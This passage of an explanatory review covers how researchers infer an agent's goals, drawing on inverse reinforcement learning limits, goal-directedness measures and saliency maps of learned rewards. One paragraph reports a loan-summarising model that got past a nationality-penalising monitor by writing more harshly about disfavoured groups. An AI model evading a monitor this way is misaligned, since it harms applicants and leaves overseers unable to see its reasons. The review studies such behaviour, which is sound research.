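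Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how reading an agent's program could help reveal its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, and he is unlikely to hold it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. In the first case, her program could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 0.5. In the second, it could estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 0.5. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's internal signals have no such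 names, so researchers would need to establish what they stand for, for example with probes.

### Which assumptions might help

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann respond to several suggested repairs to the simplicity rule. One is to count running time as well as length, which would penalise the greedy planner because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But the planner that ignores reward takes no longer than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest. It's also hard to see why the true pair should be balanced.

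They conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely reward, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some such assumptions.

A modest assumption would be that the agent gets more of what it wants than it would by acting at random. In the corridor, this excludes the minimiser and any reward for reaching cell 1, and it leaves the coin, cell 5 and moving right as possible goals. But it wrongly rules out the coin for an agent that wants the coin and always turns back at cell 4, because random steps would sometimes reach the coin and this agent never does.

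Other researchers have allowed for particular mistakes. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This avoids the no-free-lunch result by considering only some planners, so it works only if the person's actual planner is among them. A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

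### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Most analysts assume some behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out which errors in the model are safe, meaning that the recovered reward is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the true one. This distance ignores potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale, none of which affects how a reward ranks policies. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

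A wrong β is harmless by this measure. If the agent has β = 2 and the analyst assumes β = 1, the recovered reward is twice as large but still ranks every policy correctly. So β affects how much we should infer from a single step left, but not which goal we recover from a complete policy. A wrong weight on randomness is likewise harmless in the causal entropy model.

Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if the analyst needs only the right optimal policies, not the whole ranking. It then works for any agent that has some chance of taking each action and takes the best ones most often. The model of perfect optimality doesn't tolerate any error, even by this looser standard.

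A nearly correct discount factor γ does not guarantee that the inferred reward will have similar optimal policies to the true one, although Skalse and Abate presumed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that it would. Their later theorem shows that, however small the error in γ, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the two rewards can be guaranteed. This holds for all three standard behavioural models, in any environment where actions make a difference.

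The corridor shows how both the presumption and the theorem can be reasonable. Suppose the agent wants the coin and has γ = 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.89. One reward that fits is nearly right, with 1.1 for each step that ends in the coin's cell and at most 0.1 for any other step. Shaping it with γ = 0.89 and the earlier potential of 1,000 in cell 3 gives a second reward that fits equally well. But the shaping terms don't cancel at the true γ, so each visit to cell 3 loses 10, which is more than the coin is worth from cell 2. An agent trained on the second reward with γ = 0.9 would never cross cell 3, although the observed agent did.

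A wrong model of the environment can cause the same kind of error through S′-redistribution. Suppose a step right from cell 4 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the analyst believes the rate is 89 per cent. The analyst could then add −220 to the reward for each success and 1,780 for each failure, because these average to zero at 89 per cent. At the true rate they average −20 per attempt, enough to stop an agent from trying to reach the coin.

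Small errors in the estimated policy can also matter. An agent that values the coin at 0.01 per step and one that values it at −0.01 have opposite goals. Yet with β = 1, the first steps left from cell 4 about 49.5 per cent of the time and the second just over 50 per cent, so it would take thousands of observations to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate concede that such faint preferences may be rare. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because adding a large shaping term can make a tiny reward meet the minimum.

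These theorems are about guarantees, so they describe the worst reward that fits, not the one an algorithm would typically return. The bad rewards in the examples above contain values in the hundreds or thousands, so a limit on reward size would have excluded them. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might help, as long as the true reward stays in the set. Chan and colleagues, whom they cite, also found in experiments that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

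Still, the choice of γ matters. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and the evidence suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor. Engineers often choose γ for an artificial agent fairly arbitrarily, and it's hard to infer from the policy. An analyst who reports a recovered reward should therefore at least check whether a small change in γ substantially alters it.

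### What the agent believes

An analyst with the right model of the corridor can still misread the agent's goal if the agent has a different model. When the coin is moved to cell 1, an agent that keeps walking right may want the coin but not know that it has moved. Moving the coin is therefore not a clean test of whether its position matters to the agent.

Bellot and colleagues isolate this uncertainty by assuming that the observer already knows the goal. In their setting, the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can measure the utility, sees what follows each possible decision, and knows that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for everything the observer can measure after each decision in the training environment. The observer still doesn't know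 what the agent expects to happen when something changes.

An observer can rule out a decision in a new situation if every internal model that fits the data makes that decision worse than some alternative. The agent is weakly predictable in that situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, the two conditions are the same.

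The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The question is what the AI would choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, first in training and then under two internal models the AI might have.

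| Patient type | Z in training | Outcomes in training | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

In training, both models fit the data exactly and imply that treatment 1 is better. Once the second drug fixes Z at 1, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was never 1 in training.

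Among the patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 does better only for type 1, which gives it an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. The other 60 per cent of patients could all favour either treatment, so the AI might believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better. In general, when the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a treatment only if its observed disadvantage across all patients exceeds the share of patients never seen in the new condition. Here treatment 2's observed disadvantage is 20 points, well short of 60, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

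Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds get tighter if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has intervened on some of the variables that will change. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training data there is.

Behaviour also reveals little about intentions that depend on hypothetical cases. Suppose an agent's decision is fair if the agent believes the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair.

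The most demanding assumption for goal attribution is that the observer can measure the utility. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90 per cent of the time when that outcome is good. The AI might then believe that treatment 1 is up to 64 points worse, compared with 40 before. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, the bounds are completely uninformative. An IRL analyst who doesn't know the agent's beliefs is in an even weaker position than the observer in the medical example, because the goal is unknown as well.

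### Recovering goals from a list

These results concern what behaviour can guarantee, and an analyst might do much better in practice. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested this on agents whose goals they had assigned. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon game on a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", the moral alignments of Dungeons & Dragons, from lawful good to chaotic evil. These are moral outlooks, not beliefs about how the world works, so the study doesn't directly test Bellot and colleagues' bounds.

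The prompt stated the character's motivation. For wealth, it began "If it has value, you must have it." After filtering, 10,338 games remained, with about 1.2 million recorded steps. Starace and Soule trained neural networks on 70 per cent of the games to identify the character and kept 15 per cent for the final test.

The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. For belief systems, the best network managed 34 per cent, where guessing would give 11 per cent. The networks recovered 1.95 of the 2 bits needed to specify the motivation, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed for the belief system. Accuracy on belief systems ranged from 23 per cent for lawful neutral characters to 59 per cent for chaotic evil ones. Starace and Soule's explanation is that betrayal is distinctive, whereas a character might help someone out of kindness,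 duty or a wish to keep the balance.

The networks succeeded partly because they had to choose among four fixed motivations rather than all the rewards that fit the behaviour, so their success alone doesn't show that behaviour reveals what an agent wants but not its values. The fixed list can't be the whole explanation, though, because the belief systems also came from a fixed list, albeit a longer one.

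The design of the game probably matters more. Starace and Soule wrote the game's items to bring out differences between the motivations. For instance, a wealth-seeker earns full marks for taking a heavy golden idol, while a speed-seeker earns full marks for leaving it. They also kept only games in which the character earned at least 70 per cent of the available marks for acting in character. This removed many of the cases in which an agent pursues its goal badly, where it is hardest to separate the planner from the reward.

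The characters' words may also have helped the networks identify their motivations. In the final version of the game, each character asked a question before acting, and the networks received the text. A question about a sceptre's value, for example, reveals the character's motivation. But Starace and Soule report that motivations were easy to identify from the start, and the first versions of the game had no such questions.

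The networks also had thousands of labelled examples of how this particular model plays under each motivation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the labels supplied the information about the planner that behaviour alone can't provide. The result depended on these labels. When Starace and Soule gave the trained networks games played by three other language models, with the same four motivations and rules, accuracy on motivations fell to between 59 and 64 per cent. The networks still recognised nearly all of the wealth-seekers, but only 6 to 21 per cent of the safety-seekers. Accuracy on belief systems fell to between 11 and 22 per cent, close to guessing. Networks retrained on each new model might do better, but Starace and Soule didn't test this.

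The poor result for belief systems is also hard to interpret, because an assigned label may not control what a character does. In one of the paper's examples, a chaotic evil character hears a warden offer it power over helpless prisoners and reports the abuse to the authorities. The scoring system gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule suspect that the language model's safety training led to the choice. If so, some of the missing information about belief systems may never have been in the behaviour.

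Every character's goal was on the list. The networks could output only wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed, so they would have given one of those labels to a character who wanted to free every prisoner.

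## How can we tell whether an agent is pursuing anything at all?

The networks that Starace and Soule trained would have assigned one of the four motivations even to a character that wanted nothing. IRL has the same weakness. A wind-up toy whose wheels turn only one way, placed in cell 1 of the corridor, rolls to cell 5 and keeps pushing against the end wall. An agent that wants the coin does the same, so an IRL method that receives only the steps returns the same reward for both.

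McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, in their framework, every system has at least one description under which it acts optimally, given some goal and some beliefs about its surroundings. The description may be trivial, for example because no action affects the goal, and usually many other descriptions fit too. We therefore learn nothing about a system from being able to describe it as pursuing something, and need a test that some systems fail.

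### The intentional stance

Work on such tests usually goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as it should, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, whatever is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we predict that a chess program won't take our knight if it "knows" that it would then lose a rook.

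Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs, and that the strategy's success is the only way to confirm them. But the strategy works to some extent on almost everything. Dennett applies it to clams and thermostats, and recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a pump from lightning by describing what lightning wants and how to trick it. Physics predicts lightning without attributing wants to it. So to find out whether a system has a goal, we also need to know how well we could predict its behaviour without assuming one.

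### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats this question as a comparison between two competing kinds of description. A device description is a rule that maps the system's inputs directly to its responses. An agent description gives a goal and derives the behaviour from it.

A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The wind-up toy is probably borderline too. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the description of it as a device is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. This network picks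 moves without searching ahead, so a system can count as an agent by this test without planning. The test shows whether a goal is a good summary of behaviour, but not whether anything inside the system represents that goal.

Orseau and colleagues give each kind of description a prior probability of one half. Let M_agent be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_device the same average over all the candidate rules. Then

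P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, with an unknown rate of mistakes. The candidate devices chose each move using only their last move and the type of cell in front of them. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better prediction.

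| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing balloons midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

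The 66-step walk still looks like the work of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The change of balloons looks like the work of an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.1, and the device description fitted better.

The result for random movement is misleading. The method gave the device description a probability of 92 per cent only because it scored better than the one other description being compared. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both.

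Whether the triangle is better described as an agent or a device also depends on which devices we allow. If it made the same trip to a balloon a hundred times, a device with a separate rule for each cell would learn to predict the trip about as well as an agent would. Orseau and colleagues discuss the extreme case, where the devices include every computable rule and shorter programs get a higher prior. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that turns goals into actions. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But if agents aren't penalized for planning, everything may then look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for complicated goals. They accept that the answer depends on such choices, and call the probability subjective.

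### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with guessing instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in our predictions of an agent's actions when we assume that it is pursuing a utility function U, which plays the same role as a reward function here:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

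Here π is the agent's policy and |A| is the number of available actions. The prediction comes from π_β, the soft-optimal policy for U, which is the most random policy that achieves a given amount of utility. For a single choice, it is the Boltzmann policy. The measure uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions, so an agent can score well without optimizing U perfectly.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. If finding cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best β is about 1.1, which makes the model predict the cheese side with probability 0.9. Its average score per decision, using logarithms to base 2, is

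0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits.

Guessing scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit, so MEG is 0.53 bits per decision. If the mouse goes to the cheese 18 times out of 20, those choices are about 1,600 times as probable under the goal as under guessing. MEG is 0.28 bits for a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and 1 bit for a mouse that always succeeds.

Because the measure fits β, doubling the utility doesn't change the result. If we fixed β at 1, a mouse that always found the cheese would appear more strongly directed towards the doubled utility than towards the original.

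However, MEG can't distinguish an agent from a simple device. The wind-up toy scores a full bit per step for the coin, because a perfect coin-seeker would make the same moves. MEG omits the device explanation that Orseau and colleagues include, and their comparison omits guessing. A convincing case for a goal needs to show that the goal predicts the behaviour better than both a device and guessing. It also helps to know what the method returns for deliberately randomised networks.

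The score also doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores a full bit, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. But the sign would depend on how the agent performs rather than what it wants, so it would be negative even for a corridor agent that wants the coin but always turns back at cell 4.

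### When the utility is unknown

If we don't know what an agent might be pursuing, we can compute the score for every utility function in some set and take the highest. But if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure utility over other variables, such as the states the agent reaches. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative.

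An experiment tested this in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, using a neural network to search for the best utility over states. The agents walked optimally to a goal region. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best utility the search could find stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the reward it was maximising.

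Mistakes widened the difference. An agent that pursued the true reward but acted at random about a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for that reward, while the search found a utility that scored 26.1. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent rarely errs where mistakes greatly reduce its reward, such as beside a cliff, whereas this agent erred equally often everywhere. A high score for an unknown utility therefore shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but the goal that predicts it best may not be the agent's.

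A score of zero for a particular utility means that the agent gets as much of it, on average, as it would by acting at random. An agent can score zero without acting at random. For example, a mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for cheese but a full bit for being on the left. If the score is zero for every utility in the set, none of them helps us predict the agent, though a variable we left out still might. MacDermott and colleagues describe a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

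### Goals out of reach

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that such measures fail when an agent can't affect its supposed goal. If a mouse is in a grid without cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. The same is true if the supposed goal is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

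The mathematics doesn't support that conclusion. When every policy achieves the same utility, the soft-optimal policy is uniform guessing, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is zero without cheese, but point out that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed, because zero is the highest available score. That is true, but the level of goal-directedness they share is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that the score is zero in the black hole case, because the published theorem covers outcomes that the agent can't influence, and the mouse does influence its path. But the proof only needs every policy to achieve the same utility, which is the case here too.

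A weaker version of the objection is correct. A hungry mouse searching an empty grid scores zero, even though it may well want cheese. To find out whether it does, we would have to put it in a grid where it could find cheese by searching.

Limited ability causes a similar problem. As Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent may fail consistently because it can't reach a goal, not because it lacks one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent with the best it could do given its abilities:

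GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with its abilities − random return).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, making full use of its measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model manages 16.5 cm. It scores 1.5/2 = 0.75, its gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

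To estimate each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on parts of the task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part just as well. They tested eight models available by early 2025 on four block-stacking tasks. Most scored below 1 on some tasks. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, and every model took fewer of them when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

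This is a good reply where ability is limited, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that it could help. But it doesn't help with the black hole, where the best return equals the random return, so the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined.

### Which goal, exactly?

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, only mozzarella, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we have no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one.

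We can often tell by asking whether the agent would still act the same way if the situation changed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

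We can do the same with the mouse. If it goes left to reach mozzarella, we put cheddar on the right. If it then goes either way equally often, it doesn't prefer mozzarella to cheddar. If it still goes left, it may care about the kind of cheese or about the side, and we can swap the cheeses to find out which. The test works only if the mouse knows about the cheddar and adapts sensibly to the change.

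Dennett thinks that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, there is no hidden fact about which is right, and Bennett agrees in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. If the same holds for goals, there may be no answer to whether a mouse wants "cheese" or "cheese-like food" when no test could distinguish the two. That would limit how precisely we can state the mouse's goal, but it wouldn't make "the mouse wants to avoid cheese" as good a description as "the mouse wants cheese".

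### Several agents

Rajcic and Søgaard's third objection concerns two mice that choose at the same time and can each observe the other's decision. Each choice then depends on the other, which creates a loop that the causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow. If the mice are competing, each may also have to judge whether the other is bluffing. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

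We can remove the loop by dividing time more finely, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move. We can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment. An experimenter could do this with a robot mouse that follows a script. This gives a well-defined score, but only for behaviour towards that opponent. When both mice keep adapting, the amount of computation needed is a serious problem. But it is a problem with measuring goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

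### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They doubt that examining the system's internals would help, since different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and a second classifier couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted data points into classes, and anyone could have identified their task by running them on examples.

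Dennett rejects the view that our beliefs exist only "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase in Rajcic and Søgaard's title. In a passage reproduced on *The intentional stance*, a university course page, he imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics, without ever treating us as having beliefs. Their success might seem to support the view, but Dennett replies that they would be missing real patterns in our behaviour, which they could describe only from the intentional stance.

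Much of the disagreement is about which part has to be objective. Researchers have to choose the variables, the candidate utilities, the behavioural model and the environments, and different choices can change the score. But once those choices are fixed, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.53 bits for the mouse, and whether the same goal predicts its behaviour in a new maze doesn't depend on the researchers. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions openly and apply the methods only in suitable settings. Analysts who report that an agent has a goal should therefore also report which alternatives they compared it with.

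### Why language models are harder than animals

Dennett's method starts with the desires a system ought to have. For people, he lists survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, among others. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we have no such starting point for language models.

Smith and colleagues think of beliefs, desires and actions as a set of three, where knowing two often lets us work out the third. With animals, we can see the actions and usually guess the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of meat, it probably doesn't know the meat is there. With language models, we can't be sure of either the desires or the beliefs. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the error that training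 minimises, to saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

A language model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. A change to the prompt can alter what the model seems to believe, or lead it to play a character. And in a plain conversation it only produces text, so we can't check its statements against its actions.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been trying to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some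 applicants. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but say that confirming this would take further investigation.

Attribution is easier when the user supplies the goal. If a coding assistant keeps using the wrong package manager, we say that it thinks the project uses that one, and correcting the prompt usually fixes the problem. Everitt and colleagues also rely on a supplied goal, measuring only how far a model pursues the one in its prompt. They acknowledge that training may have given it other goals, such as keeping its answers short. So a model that stopped measuring its blocks too soon may not have cared much about the tower, or it may have cared more about being brief. If we told it that length doesn't matter and it then measured more, we still wouldn't know whether we had removed a competing goal or just given it a new instruction to follow.

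## What do saliency maps and counterfactual inputs show about a learned reward?

A reward function can be as hard to interpret as the agent it describes. The corridor's coin reward fits on one line, but most reward models, and many rewards learned through IRL, are neural networks that take in an image or text and return a single number. We can compute that number for any situation without knowing what it depends on.

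Michaud and colleagues give two reasons for examining the reward network directly instead of training an agent on it and observing its behaviour. First, if the agent behaves badly, we can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the training failed. Second, a goal may be simpler than the behaviour that serves it. In an example they borrow from Yudkowsky, a visitor being driven to the airport by a local friend can't predict the turns but knows the destination.

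### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. For each part of the input xᵢ, such as the brightness of one pixel, it shows the size of

∂R/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the reward R changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. A pixel with a gradient of zero may still matter, for instance if the network responds only to large changes in brightness.

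An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each patch of the picture is blurred in turn. Blurring whole patches suits video games, where an object covers many pixels and changing just one may not affect the reward.

Both maps show where a network is sensitive, but not what it is responding to there. To find that out, Michaud and colleagues made counterfactual inputs, pictures they edited by hand to test a particular guess. They also tried several more elaborate saliency methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these worked poorly on their networks.

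### A reward for not seeing the goal

In Michaud and colleagues' first experiment, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each step an expert agent took. Because they fitted the network directly to the true reward, it had cleaner data than IRL or human judgements would provide.

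The game's code finds the goal blocks in the first picture and checks whether the agent covers one in the second. But the network's gradients were much larger in the second picture than in the first. This suggested that the network was using a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible in the second picture and 1 if not. The shortcut gives the right answer in normal play because the block disappears only when the agent covers it.

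The hand-made inputs confirmed the guess. When the researchers removed the goal block, the network's output was close to 1, even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goal blocks, it was a large negative number. The saliency map alone couldn't distinguish a reward for visible blocks from a penalty for them, because it showed only the size of each gradient.

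Michaud and colleagues tested this learned reward on a grid with goal blocks in both corners. The network's output was now about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative otherwise, quite unlike the true reward. Agents trained on this output still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a block still hides the block and so raises the output.

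The shortcut would matter if the grid contained an object that removed every goal block when the agent touched it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward. This thought experiment shows how a wrong reward can still produce the right behavior after one change in the environment but not after another.

### Reading the score

The second experiment used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, and a network for each that predicted when the player scored a point. The occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball in Breakout, but in Seaquest they highlighted the score display. Seaquest updates the display at the moment it gives the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates its display one step later, so the network can't use that change to predict the reward.

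When Michaud and colleagues erased the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier, as expected from the maps. They also trained agents for 10 million steps on either the true reward or the learned one, with and without the display. The table gives each agent's true return.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
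|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Erased | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Erased | 934 | 540 |

In Seaquest, erasing the score display reduced return by 24 per cent for the agent with the learned reward and by 47 per cent for the agent with the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display. In Breakout, where the reward network didn't rely on the display, erasing it still reduced return under the learned reward by 37 per cent. So we can't attribute the fall in Seaquest to the reward network's reliance on the score. The agents also saw the screen and may have used the display themselves, or the differences may be due to chance, since the results have no error ranges.

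### When a change in reward matters

Saliency methods treat all changes in a network's output as equally important, but many of those changes make no difference to behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely, even if those two rewards are nearly equal.

Potential shaping causes the same problem. A saliency map of a network that computed the shaped coin reward would highlight cell 3, where the reward changes most, although the agent only passes through it.

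Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag many harmless differences along with the serious ones. But they also warn that the methods can miss problems, so "conservative" may be too generous.

A reward network can also score well on test data and still produce terrible behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks for three simulated robot tasks. The networks learned from 52,326 comparisons between attempts, which a program had labelled using the true reward. On new pairs, they picked the better attempt 93 to 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often robots trained with these learned rewards succeeded.

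| Task | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a patient | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 97% | 1% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the training. The feeding robot, for example, moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The spoon approached from the front in almost all the recorded attempts, so the network had learned to reward moving it further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth.

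The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. A gradient map helps explain this, because it showed that the learned reward increased with the speed of one joint. The gradient mattered because the robot could make that speed very large, so Tien and colleagues had to read the map together with the range of values each input took. They got much stronger evidence by removing the inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, and training again. The robot did far better, and it did worse the more of those inputs they left in.

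### Testing the stories people tell about maps

Few researchers check their reading of a saliency map this way. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

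Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. These concerned agents' policies, not reward networks, but saliency maps work the same way for both. Blurring part of a screen can produce a picture the game would never show, and the network's response to it may mean little. They therefore used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter change the state of the game, for example by moving bricks. They made three kinds of saliency map for each altered game.

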